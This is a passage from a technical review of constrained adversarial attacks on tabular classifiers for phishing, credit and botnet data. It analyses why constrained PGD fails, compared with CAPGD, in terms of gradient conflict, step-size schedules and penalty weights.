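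### How studies from 2025 and 2026 check validity

Later studies use the words "constrained" and "valid" for quite different checks, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those above.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) keep the strictest standard in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, reporting robust accuracy under the full written constraints for the phishing, credit and intensive-care data. They attack TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are pre-trained on synthetic tables and classify a new row by comparing it with labelled examples. On the credit data, a combination of CAPGD and MoEvA2 reduced the models' accuracy to 8.5% and 10.2%. The study excluded the botnet data, where constrained PGD fails most completely, because its 756 features exceed the models' limit of 500.

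*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also counts an attack as successful only if it satisfies the relations between features. It looks for the smallest change that fools the model and satisfies every constraint, including non-linear ones such as a limit on the ratio of two features. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* tests constrained PGD on the credit data and reports robust accuracy along with the sum of the squared violations of six relations. Unlike a yes-or-no check, this sum distinguishes an instalment that is wrong by a cent from one that is wrong by 30 dollars.

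The point at which an attack enforces the constraints can matter more than the attack itself. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran CAPGD on Lending Club loans in three ways and counted the rows that were valid and changed the model's prediction. When they ignored the constraints during the attack and discarded invalid rows afterwards, an average of 3.7 rows met both conditions. When they recalculated the instalment from its formula after every update, the number rose to 2,071. When they also froze the features that a borrower can't control, it reached 2,832.3.

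Zeng and colleagues also report what share of the rows that changed the prediction were valid, the same ratio as the 44.7% for constrained PGD in 2021. It was 0.1% for the attack that ignored the constraints, before they discarded any rows. It rose to 73.2% with the instalment formula and to 100% when they also froze features. The last two versions each changed about 2,830 predictions, so freezing features made more rows valid without weakening the attack. Freezing probably helped because an attack cannot break a relation between features that it does not change.

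Other studies don't use hand-written relations. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* uses CaFA's mined constraints and a solver to check and correct each row, so the errors in those constraints carry over to the corrected rows. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* found that 13 of the 53 studies it reviewed enforce constraints only implicitly, mostly with generative models that learn what real rows look like. According to the review, such models often capture complex relations between features poorly.

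The weakest validity checks test each feature separately. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* demonstrates validity by showing that categorical features, such as connection state, keep values that exist. This check catches nonexistent categories but misses combinations of existing values that cannot occur together.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) applies a simplified "constrained PGD" to network traffic. The attack keeps each feature within its observed range, but it treats every feature as mutable and does not check types or relations. Nassiri and colleagues state these limits and do not claim that the altered rows correspond to real traffic. At the largest budget, the attack changed the predictions of XGBoost, a common decision-tree model, on 64.7% of the rows from one dataset. That figure corresponds to M in the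 2021 paper, not to C&M.

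## The explanation from conflicting gradients

Constrained PGD produced no valid rows on the botnet data, and Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the number of constraints. Each of the 360 constraints adds a term to the function that the attack differentiates, and these terms contribute "diverse, non-co-linear, or even opposed gradients". A single step then has to follow many directions at once. They cite two studies of attacks on models that assign several labels or perform several tasks as support, but they don't report measuring the gradients in their own attack.

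Adding penalties can slow progress on the loss even if no gradients oppose each other. Suppose the loss and all 360 penalties had gradients of equal length, each at right angles to all the others. Their sum would be √361 = 19 times as long as any one of them, so a step of length 1 along the sum would move the row only 1/19 in the direction of each. This dilution would fit one botnet result, in which the share of rows that fooled the model fell from 100% to 17.57%. It would not explain why no row was valid. Because 360 of the 361 terms are penalties, the same step would reduce the total penalty at 99.9% of the fastest possible rate. Conflicting gradients can explain the invalid rows only if the penalties also conflict with one another.

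### Conflict as an angle

The angle φ between two gradients g and h follows from

cos φ = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

where g · h is the sum of their products, feature by feature, and ‖g‖ is the L2 length of g. The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for gradients in opposite directions. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if their cosine is negative. They studied training, in which one network learns several tasks and each task has its own loss.

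The definition also applies to constrained PGD, with a change of sign. The attack subtracts the penalty gradients, so the vectors to compare are ∇l and −∇penalty. If the cosine between them is negative, a small step along the loss gradient increases the violation.

### Two broken constraints that share a feature

Suppose a traffic dataset records the shortest, average and longest connection times in each minute as fractions a, b and c of that minute. The constraints are a ≤ b and b ≤ c. An attack with a budget of 0.2 has moved the original row from (0.40, 0.42, 0.43) to (0.50, 0.42, 0.38), which breaks both constraints. Suppose also that the loss gradient is (0.6, −0.3, −0.2) everywhere.

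| | a (shortest) | b (average) | c (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Minus the penalty gradient for a ≤ b | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minus the penalty gradient for b ≤ c | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Sign of the sum | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The penalty gradients cancel for b, which appears in both constraints, so b moves only according to the loss gradient. For a, the penalty's −1 outweighs the loss gradient's 0.6, so a falls even though raising it would increase the loss. The cosine between the loss gradient and the term for a ≤ b is −0.91, and the cosine between the two penalty terms is −0.50. The loss gradient and the term for b ≤ c are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.10.

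Despite these conflicts, a small step along the sum would reduce both violations, b − c eleven times as fast as a − b. But the 2021 update keeps only the signs, so a and b both fall by the full step size and a − b doesn't change. A small enough signed step still improves the attack's total objective, but it divides the improvement differently among the terms.

With a step size of 0.05, the signed attack moves to (0.45, 0.37, 0.43), which breaks a ≤ b by 0.08. The next update moves it to (0.40, 0.42, 0.38), which breaks b ≤ c by 0.04, and the attack then alternates between these two invalid rows forever. If it instead divides the sum by its length and keeps the same step size, it reaches a valid row on the fifth update and leaves it on the sixth. The gradients conflict in the same way in both versions, so the angles alone don't determine whether the attack finds a valid row.

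### The multi-label and multi-task parallels

The first study that Simonetto and colleagues cite is a close match in form. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Song, Jin and colleagues attacked image classifiers that decide which of 20 labels, such as "person" or "sheep", apply to an image. One of their attacks minimises the size of the change to the image plus a weighted sum of penalties, one for each label that is not yet on the intended side of its threshold. In some runs the goal was to change 2 labels and keep the other 18, and in others it was to change all 20.

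| Dataset | Goal | Target labels left unchanged | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | Change 2, keep 18 | 5.0% | 2.45 |
| VOC 2007 | Change all 20 | 55.1% | 9.19 |
| VOC 2012 | Change 2, keep 18 | 1.7% | 2.39 |
| VOC 2012 | Change all 20 | 5.2% | 9.97 |

The objective has 20 penalties in every row of this table, but the rows differ in whether 2 or 20 of them are above zero at the start. The results therefore suggest that broken constraints, rather than constraints in general, make an attack harder. Even 20 broken constraints did little to hinder the attack on VOC 2012, which changed almost 95% of the labels.

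Song and colleagues also write that several linear constraints are "hard to be jointly accommodated", but they are describing a different attack, which approximates the model by linear functions and solves for all labels together instead of adding up penalties. Because it solves equations rather than inequalities, it also moves labels that are already correct towards their thresholds, which may be why its changes were the largest. The study measured errors and the size of changes, but didn't measure the angles between gradients.

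The multi-task study tests an earlier claim about cancelling gradients. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) considered attacks on all the tasks of one network at once, such as segmenting an image and estimating depth. If the M task gradients are independent and have mean zero, the typical length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. With a shorter gradient, a small change to the image can't raise the joint loss as much. Mao and colleagues measured this length and found that it generally fell as they added tasks, except with depth estimation. Constrained PGD rescales its gradient, so a shorter sum would not weaken it directly, but the dilution among many directions still applies.

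Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, then tested the claim on 935 models covering combinations of 11 tasks. The claim held for attacks with an L2 budget, which the credit and botnet experiments used, but not reliably for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. In a model that only estimates depth, PGD raised the error by 561%. When PGD attacked depth and segmentation together in one model, the depth error rose by 199% and the segmentation error by 85%, about as much as in a model without the depth task.

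This is evidence that objectives can interfere in a gradient attack, although it doesn't distinguish opposed gradient directions from unequal gradient sizes. But Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that a model's vulnerability depends mainly on how vulnerable its individual tasks are, not on how many tasks it has. They also found that Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, raised the error on one task by up to five times as much as plain PGD did. Auto-PGD doesn't remove conflicts between gradients, so part of plain PGD's weakness came from how it searched.

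### Removing the conflicting part

If conflict is the cause, removing it should help. Yu and colleagues proposed a method for this in training, called PCGrad. When two gradients g and h have a negative cosine, it replaces g with

g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h

which is at right angles to h. In the example with three durations, applying this to the loss gradient and the term for a ≤ b turns (0.6, −0.3, −0.2) into (0.15, 0.15, −0.2). The new gradient raises a and b equally, so it no longer worsens that violation. It does, however, conflict with the term for b ≤ c, which the original loss gradient did not. PCGrad therefore goes through the other gradients one by one, in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that this order matters in practice, and takes it as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

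Another method, MGDA, looks for one direction that improves every objective. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) describes it as finding the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. For the three durations, that vector points along (17, 18, 19). A step in this direction raises all three durations, the shortest least and the longest most. The loss increases and both violations shrink, although slowly. Taking the signs of this vector gives the step (1, 1, 1), which leaves both violations unchanged, so an attack that used MGDA would also have to stop taking signs.

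Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", because the sum of the gradients still points in the right direction for the combined objective. They expect harm when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along the step. Constrained PGD may well meet the curvature condition, because a penalty's gradient jumps to or from zero where the row crosses the constraint boundary.

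Later studies of training disagree on whether removing conflict helps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning*, argue that it helps. Their method removes every conflict by considering all the other gradients together, and they report stable performance across tasks. In *FISHER* (2026), a model for recognising aquatic species, the gradients for classification and segmentation kept conflicting until the designers blocked some paths between the two tasks.

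However, *Recon* (2023) measured the angles between gradients throughout training and found that methods such as PCGrad made conflicts only slightly rarer, and in some cases more common. In *TRINITY* (2026), which trains a model to find video highlights, the cosines between gradients were negative early in training, then settled near zero, with or without a method for aligning the gradients. According to *PiKE* (2025), conflicts are common in vision models but rare in the training of large language models.

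The clearest evidence that an optimiser can improve results without reducing gradient conflict is in *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025), which trained one network on three street-scene tasks. With equal weights on the three losses, the network performed 10.62% worse on average than separate networks, but with the best of 20 sets of fixed weights it performed 1.42% better. Multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change the direction of its gradient, so the weights improved the result without directly removing any conflict.

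In these studies, gradients update a network's parameters over many batches of data, whereas in constrained PGD they update the features of a single row. The studies show that gradient conflict can be measured and is sometimes harmful, but not that it causes invalid rows.

### How many constraints can conflict

The figure of 360 terms overstates the possible conflict. Satisfied inequalities have zero gradients, so only broken constraints can conflict with other terms, and a constraint that involves only immutable features never contributes. Simonetto and colleagues don't report how many constraints were broken at each update.

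Many of the penalty terms probably don't interact. Two relations within different port groups of the botnet data share no features, so the cosine between their gradients is zero. With signed steps, they don't dilute each other either, because every feature moves by the full step size however many other constraints are broken. They affect each other only if the row exceeds the perturbation budget and projection shrinks all the changes together.

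Linear constraints have a further property that limits conflict. Let x be an invalid row, x₀ the original row and p the penalty for a broken linear constraint. The penalty is convex, so its graph never falls below its tangent:

p(x₀) ≥ p(x) + ∇p(x) · (x₀ − x)

The original row is valid, so p(x₀) is zero, and therefore

−∇p(x) · (x₀ − x) ≥ p(x) > 0

Every broken linear constraint thus contributes a vector that points at least partly back towards the original row. Two such vectors can conflict, as the terms for a ≤ b and b ≤ c do, but they can't point in exactly opposite directions, and no set of them can cancel out completely. This applies to 326 of the 360 botnet constraints. However, a large enough loss gradient can still cancel the penalty vectors, and the guarantee applies only to the sum before the attack takes its signs.

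The number of constraints is also a poor predictor of failure across datasets. In 2024, constrained PGD achieved nothing on the credit data, which has about 10 relations. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' run on the adult data, which has 5,000, about a quarter of its rows were valid. The settings differed too much for a clean comparison, but these results don't fit a simple rule that more constraints mean fewer valid rows.

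### How to measure the angles

No later study appears to have measured the angles between the terms' gradients in constrained PGD. The nearest claim about tabular attacks is in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, which attributes the oscillation of two earlier attacks to conflicting gradients. Those attacks look for a single change that works on many rows, and the gradients that conflict come from different rows rather than different constraints.

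Measuring whether the gradients conflict would take little compute, since the 2021 networks have only three hidden layers. At every update, the experimenter would compute the loss gradient and the gradient of each broken constraint separately, using only scaled, mutable features. The gradients must all come from the same row at the same update. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows why with a dataset of molecules. When the gradients for two tasks came from different molecules, their cosines reflected differences between the molecules as well as between the tasks.

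The experimenter can then summarize the cosines as a conflict rate, the share of pairs with a negative cosine. *Wav2Arrest 2.0* (2025) tracks such a rate while training a model to predict cardiac arrest. For constrained PGD, the experimenter should compute separate rates for conflicts between the loss and a penalty, which could explain valid rows that don't fool the model, and for conflicts between penalties, which could explain rows that stay invalid. Because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, the experimenter should also record how many broken constraints each actual step makes worse.

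The angles between the gradients would not be enough to show that conflict causes the failure. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), learning several properties together hurt performance although the gradients were almost at right angles. A second experiment would therefore run the attack with and without a method such as MGDA, on the same rows and with the same step sizes. Both runs would have to update the rows without taking the sign of the gradient. If conflict between the terms keeps rows invalid, the run with MGDA should produce clearly more valid rows on the botnet data.

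## The explanation from step sizes

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues offered a different explanation for constrained PGD's low success rate. They suspected that their first study had not explored gradient attacks thoroughly enough, and that the same penalties would work with a better optimiser. They named four weaknesses of the old one:

1. The step size shrinks on a fixed schedule, whatever the model or the data. They conjecture that this schedule is a poor one.
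2. The attack ignores its own progress, so it can't react when the objective stops rising.
3. It doesn't check between updates whether the row is valid, and may get stuck among invalid rows.
4. It starts only from the original row, although gradient attacks often benefit from a random start.

CAPGD was built to test this explanation. It keeps the objective of constrained PGD but changes the search. None of the changes is designed to remove conflicts between gradients, so if those conflicts were the main obstacle, CAPGD should do little better than constrained PGD.

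### How far the old schedule could move a row

In a run of K updates, counted from k = 0, the old schedule sets the step size to

η(k) = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This divides a long run into seven blocks, each with steps a tenth as long as those in the block before. With 1,000 updates, a block lasts 142 updates. With 10 updates, ⌊10/7⌋ is 1, so the step shrinks tenfold after every single update. The 2024 experiments used 10 updates and an ε of 0.5, which gives steps of 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005 and so on.

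If the attack scales each gradient to unit length, the step size equals the distance the row moves in that step. The ten steps add up to at most 0.11ε, or 0.056, so the attack could use only a ninth of its budget. If the number of dots in a web address ranged from 0 to 10, adding a single dot would take a distance of 0.1, which is more than all ten steps could cover.

The schedule seems designed for long runs. The steps can't add up to the full budget in fewer than 70 updates, and the formula divides by zero with fewer than 7. Simonetto and colleagues write that they reused the original papers' settings for existing attacks, but the 2021 experiments ran constrained PGD for 1,000 updates, not 10.

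The short run also leaves the penalties almost no time to correct violations. The first step makes up 90% of the total distance, and it follows the loss alone wherever the constraints are inequalities. The other nine steps together are only a ninth as long, so they can't undo much of it. For example, if the loss gradient is (0.6, −0.8) at the earlier row of connection times, (0.40, 0.41), a first step of 0.05 moves the row to (0.43, 0.37). This breaks the constraint a ≤ b by 0.06. Even if every later step moved straight back towards the valid region, the final violation would still be 0.052.

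These figures depend on how the program rescales the gradient, and the published descriptions differ on this. If it uses only the sign of each gradient component, every mutable feature moves by the full step size, and the L2 distance grows with the square root of the number of mutable features. The ten steps could then cover up to 0.59ε on the credit data (28 mutable features) and 0.88ε on the phishing data (63). The first step would still account for about 90% of that distance.

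The 2024 formula has no rescaling, which would make the step lengths erratic. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. If the model gives a fraudulent address a 99% probability of being fraudulent, the loss gradient is a hundredth of the gradient of the model's raw score, and the row barely moves. A penalty in original units can instead make the steps too large. In the earlier example, the gradient for the hostname constraint had a length of about 1,020, so a step size of 0.05 would move the row a distance of 51, about a hundred times the budget, before projection brought it back.

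TabularBench's reference page doesn't mention gradient scaling. Its developer guide links to cpgd.py, where readers can check for scaling before relying on the 0.11ε figure.

One published result does not fit the calculation well. The 2023 preprint by Simonetto and colleagues describes the same settings with unit-length gradients, yet constrained PGD reduced RLN's robust accuracy on the phishing data to 21.7%. In 2024, a stronger attack that combines CAPGD with MoEvA2 reduced RLN's robust accuracy only to 36.5% with a budget of 0.25. An attack limited to a distance of 0.056 could hardly have done better. Unless the two RLN models differ greatly, the 2023 code probably took longer steps than the preprint implies.

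### CAPGD with the same penalties

CAPGD starts with a step size of 2ε, so its first update can reach the edge of the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the objective. It also halves the step if the best objective value has not improved since the previous checkpoint and it did not halve the step there. Even if a run of ten updates halves the step at every checkpoint, the step sizes add up to about 11ε, nearly a hundred times the total under the old schedule.

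The attack differs from constrained PGD in other ways too. It uses momentum, so each update repeats a quarter of the previous movement. It runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, and it applies its repair step after every update. It also keeps the row with the highest objective instead of the last one.

The table gives each model's robust accuracy in per cent after constrained PGD, after CAPGD, and after three versions of CAPGD that each lack one component. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

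| Data | Model | Constrained PGD | CAPGD | CAPGD without adaptive steps | CAPGD from a random start only | CAPGD from the original row only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 91.9 | 10.9 | 34.6 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| Phishing | RLN | 92.8 | 12.6 | 30.2 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| Phishing | VIME | 90.7 | 56.3 | 65.2 | 58.1 | 56.9 |
| Phishing | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 73.0 |
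| Phishing | TabNet | 88.5 | 19.3 | 34.4 | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Credit | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 44.4 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Credit | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Credit | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Credit | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| Credit | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 10.8 |

Averaged over the five models, robust accuracy after CAPGD is 57 points lower than after constrained PGD on the phishing data and 49 points lower on the credit data. CAPGD also beat MoEvA2 in five of these ten cases. On the credit data, for example, VIME's robust accuracy was 2.6% after CAPGD and 24.1% after MoEvA2. Penalty gradients, despite any conflicts between them, can therefore guide an attack to valid adversarial examples on both datasets. On the botnet data, however, CAPGD failed as completely as constrained PGD.

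The number of updates was not the limit either. Simonetto and colleagues also ran the combined attack with only five CAPGD updates, followed by MoEvA2 on the rows that CAPGD had not solved. This lowered VIME's robust accuracy on the credit data to 3.2%, compared with 24.1% under MoEvA2 alone, so five updates were enough for CAPGD to solve many rows that MoEvA2 missed. Ten updates were too few for constrained PGD, probably because its steps became negligible after the first one or two.

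### What the ablations isolate

Removing the adaptive steps weakened CAPGD in all ten cases. On the phishing data, it raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 10.9% to 34.6%. Constrained PGD left the same model at 91.9%, so CAPGD kept 57 points of its 81-point advantage without adaptive steps. Across the five models, adaptive steps account for about a quarter of CAPGD's advantage over constrained PGD on the phishing data and about a tenth on the credit data.

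Step size may explain more than this comparison shows. The paper doesn't state which step size the version without adaptive steps used, and neither does TabularBench, which only lists a switch for turning the adaptation off. If that version kept the initial step of 2ε throughout, the comparison measures only the benefit of halving the step. It leaves out the benefit of starting with a step twenty times as long as constrained PGD's, which could be much larger.

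Without the random start, CAPGD begins where constrained PGD does, and average robust accuracy against it rises by only 3 points on the phishing data and 4.5 points on the credit data. Part of this rise may come from making one attempt per row instead of two. The starting point, the fourth weakness on the list, therefore can't explain constrained PGD's failure.

Starting an attack from a random point can also work worse than starting from the original row. On the credit data, CAPGD left TabNet with 33.1% robust accuracy when it used only a random start and 10.8% when it used only the original row. A random point usually breaks constraints that the original row satisfies. In preliminary experiments in 2021, Simonetto and colleagues similarly found that MoEvA2 worked better when it started from copies of the original row than from random rows.

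CAPGD addresses the third weakness only in part. Its repair step doesn't cover every relation, and removing that step hurt the attack only on the credit data. CAPGD also returns the row with the highest objective (loss minus penalties), even if that row is invalid. If an early row is valid and fools the model, but a later invalid row has a higher objective, the attack returns the later row and counts as having failed.

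No ablation removes momentum or the rule of keeping the best row, and none removes several components at once. On the phishing data, however, removing the repair step or either starting point changes little, so the longer steps are the most likely source of the remaining advantage. A direct test would run constrained PGD on the 2024 models and change only the step schedule, for example by holding the step at 0.1ε or 2ε for all ten updates. Simonetto and colleagues don't report such a run. Measuring how far the failed rows had moved would also help. If short steps were the cause, most of these rows should lie close to the originals, and the model should still classify them correctly.

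### The longer runs of 2021

The calculation for ten updates doesn't apply to the first experiments. With 1,000 updates and unit-length gradients, the first 142 steps alone add up to 14.2ε, about fourteen times the distance from the centre of the budget to its edge. Constrained PGD still succeeded on only 9.85% of the credit rows. In the 2021 paper, the first block of steps added up to 7.1ε in the run of 500 updates and 28.5ε in the run of 2,000, but this fourfold increase in available distance raised success by less than two percentage points.

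The experiments with larger budgets are consistent with this. The step size is proportional to ε, so raising ε from 0.1 to 0.4 also made every step four times as long, and the success rate stayed level. The larger budget may have helped and the longer steps hurt by about the same amount, but the problem can't have been that the steps were too short.

This reply assumes that the 2021 runs used the schedule that the later paper attributes to the original implementation. The 2021 formula has a single step size, α, with no decay. If α was constant, the attack may have kept stepping back and forth across the constraints, as in the earlier examples with connection times. With the schedule, these swings shrink tenfold from block to block, but the attack also can no longer move far. After the first two blocks, the remaining 716 updates can shift the row by at most 0.16ε in total, which is 0.03 for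 the credit data.

The optimiser may still have been weak for other reasons, since even plain PGD, without penalties, fooled the 2021 credit model on less than a quarter of rows. The cause could be the steps, the single starting point or an uninformative loss gradient. CAPGD might have done better, but neither paper on CAPGD includes the 2021 networks.

Of the constrained PGD rows that fooled the model, 44.7% were valid. If that share had stayed the same while every row fooled the model, the attack would still have succeeded less than half as often as MoEvA2. This is only a rough guide, because a different search could change the share.

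### How much step size can explain in each study

The step schedule could explain most of the failure in the 2024 phishing results. The same penalties worked once the search changed, and cutting the step size tenfold after every update would have severely limited a ten-update run under either method of rescaling. The schedule could also explain much of the 2024 credit result, but there the repair step and the second starting point contributed noticeably to CAPGD's advantage too.

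In the 2021 credit experiment, the attack could move much farther than it needed to, so short steps explain almost none of the failure. Overshooting or a poor search may explain some of the rows that did not fool the model. In the run by Ben-Tov and colleagues, 100 steps of equal size fooled the model on almost every row, so short steps also can't be why most of those rows were invalid. However, because the steps never shrank, they may have kept some rows from settling within the constraints.

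## The explanation from fixed and badly balanced weights

CAPGD changed the search but kept the objective of constrained PGD, in which every penalty weight is fixed at 1. The weights determine how much extra loss offsets a given violation. If they are too small, even a perfect search can end at an invalid row.

### Exchange rates between loss and violations

The loss in these attacks is usually cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Adding 1 to the loss divides p by about 2.7. With a penalty weight of 1, that gain offsets one unit of violation, whatever the unit is. The unit is one dollar for the instalment formula, one character for the hostname rule, and 100 percentage points for a rule about shares of links.

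The sum nearly rules out some invalid rows but barely discourages others. When an attack cuts the loan from 10,000 to 9,000 dollars without changing the instalment, the instalment is wrong by 33.21 dollars, and p would have to fall by a factor of more than 200 trillion to offset the penalty. On the phishing page where 100% of links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, the shares exceed the possible total by 0.2, and a fall in p from 50% to 41% is enough to offset the penalty.

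Scaling the features to between 0 and 1 replaces these rates with others that are just as arbitrary. A unit then stands for a feature's whole range, so one extreme loan in the training data can change the penalty for violating a constraint by one dollar.

The rates also depend on the model. Multiplying all the raw scores of a two-class model by 10 doesn't change its predictions. But it raises the loss on a row that the model misclassified by a margin of 1 from 1.3 to 10, so a penalty of 2 outweighs the loss before the change but not after it. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), which deals with images, avoids this problem by measuring misclassification with a ratio of score differences.

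Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own and rarely transfers from one task to another, so people have to find it by trial and error. In one experiment, they trained a network that was meant to use at most half of its connections. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They needed seven training runs to find a weight, 0.221, that came within a percentage point of the target.

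### One constraint with three penalties

Suppose a row has a single feature x, which starts at 0 and may change by up to 5. The loss is 2x and the only constraint is x ≤ 1, so the valid row with the highest loss has x = 1.

| Penalty when x > 1 | Objective when x > 1 | Highest point | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1 (weight 1) | x + 1 | x = 5, the edge of the budget | no |
| 3(x − 1) (weight 3) | 3 − x | x = 1 | yes |
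| w(x − 1)² (weight w) | 2x − w(x − 1)² | x = 1 + 1/w, or 5 if that is lower | no |

With a linear penalty, the outcome depends on whether the loss or the penalty rises faster. The loss rises by 2 per unit of x. At a weight of 1, the penalty rises by only half as much, so x keeps increasing to the edge of the budget. A weight of 3 makes the penalty rise faster than the loss.

The squared penalty is almost flat near x = 1, so it can't offset the slope of the loss until x has passed the limit. A larger weight w brings x closer to 1 but never all the way. With a weight of 100, x stops at 1.01. A larger weight also makes the search harder, because plain gradient steps overshoot by more each time if the step size is above 1/w. A weight of 100 therefore requires a step size below 0.01.

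Constrained PGD uses penalties of the linear kind. This was a sound choice, provided the weights are large enough.

### When a fixed weight is large enough

The exact-penalty theorem, a standard result in optimisation, states how large the weights must be. Let x* be a valid row with the highest loss among the valid rows around it. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The loss and the constraint functions have continuous second derivatives near x*.
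2. At x*, the gradient of the loss equals a sum of constraint gradients, each times a number λᵢ, its Lagrange multiplier. For an inequality a ≤ b, the multiplier is not negative, and it is zero if the constraint holds with room to spare.
3. The loss minus the constraint functions, each times its multiplier, curves downwards at x* in every direction that, to first order, breaks no constraint and leaves the loss unchanged.
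4. Each penalty weight wᵢ is larger than the absolute value of λᵢ.

Then x* is a strict local maximum of

loss − Σ wᵢ · violationᵢ

where the violation is abs(a − b) for an equality and max(0, a − b) for an inequality.

A multiplier measures roughly how much the best achievable loss rises when the constraint loosens by one unit. If the limit in the example moves from 1 to 1.1, the best loss rises from 2 to 2.2, so the multiplier is 2. The penalty therefore works with a weight of 3, which exceeds the multiplier, but not with a weight of 1.

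Under the theorem, a finite weight on an absolute-value penalty is enough to make x* a local maximum, and raising the weight further doesn't move that maximum. A squared penalty has no such weight unless the multiplier is zero. Even with an absolute-value penalty, a higher maximum may exist at an invalid row, and an attack with finite steps may not settle at x*.

Tabular constraints only partly meet the conditions. Integer types, lists of permitted values and the penalties for "or" constraints don't come from smooth functions, and many neural networks are not differentiable everywhere. The multipliers are also unknown until the problem is solved.

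A rough calculation shows that a weight of 1 could be too small for the credit data. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 74%, which is a loss of 0.30. To push the probability below 50%, an attack must raise the loss to about 0.69. With the 2021 budget of 0.2, the loss must rise by about 2 per unit of distance on average. The penalty for a ≤ b rises by at most √2, or about 1.41, per unit of distance. If the 2021 attack computed its penalties on scaled features, the loss could outweigh the penalty for such a constraint. If it computed them in dollars, the weight was probably more than enough for the instalment formula.

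### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues also give an example in which no weight works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90°, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = 30°, where cos x is 0.87. Adding the constraint function with a fixed weight c gives

cos x + c · sin x

This function is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at one end. It equals 1 at 0° and c at 90°. For any c below 1, including the correct Lagrange multiplier of 0.58, the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the constraint. For any c above 1, the minimum is at 0°, which satisfies the constraint with far more room than necessary but gives the worst possible objective value.

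The example comes from a pair of 2021 blog posts. The first, Degrave and Korshunova's *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, compares gradient descent on a weighted sum of two losses to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane. The edge of the region the pebble can reach is the curve of best trade-offs between the losses. If this curve bulges towards lower losses, changing the weight changes the plane's tilt and moves the pebble's resting place smoothly along the curve. If it bends the other way, the pebble always rolls to one of the curve's two ends, and changing the weight affects only how many starting points lead to each.

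However, the example does not directly refute constrained PGD. It penalises sin x itself, even where the constraint holds, whereas constrained PGD penalises only violations. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism. With such a penalty, the function to minimise becomes

cos x + w · max(0, sin x − 0.5)

Its value is 0.87 at 30° and 0.5w at 90°, so any weight above √3, or 1.73, puts the minimum at the correct solution.

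The concave shape still causes trouble at lower weights. The exact-penalty theorem requires only a weight above 0.58, and with a weight of 1 the solution at 30° is a local minimum, but the value is lower at 90°, where it is 0.5. Gradient descent that approaches from below in small steps stops near 30°. If a step takes it past 45°, where the slope reverses, it continues to 90°. In a non-convex problem, a weight that satisfies the theorem can therefore still be too small for an attack that takes long steps.

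### One weight for thousands of rows

An attack solves a separate optimisation problem for each row, with its own multipliers. Rony and colleagues cite earlier findings that the best penalty weight for attacks on image models varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models. A weight that suits one loan application may therefore be far too small or too large for another.

The 2021 credit results are compatible with this explanation. Most of constrained PGD's failures were valid rows that did not fool the model, but some were invalid rows that did. A single weight that was too large for many rows and too small for others would cause both kinds of failure. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' run, most rows fooled the model but were invalid. The lower weight of 0.1 may explain this, although their data, models and step sizes also differed.

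Other results count against the weights as the main cause. On the botnet data, the penalties sharply reduced the share of rows that fooled the model. That share should have stayed high if all the weights had been too small. The balance between the penalties may still have been wrong.

CAPGD's results are stronger counter-evidence. With the same weights, it found valid adversarial examples against RLN for nearly all the credit rows, so a weight of 1 was adequate there, at least with the repair step handling the equalities. Badly chosen weights might explain some of the cases in which CAPGD did worse than MoEvA2. Simonetto and colleagues report that TabTransformer's robust accuracy on the credit data was 27.1% after CAPGD and 10.7% after MoEvA2, and that STG's on the phishing data was 72.6% and 58.2%, respectively.

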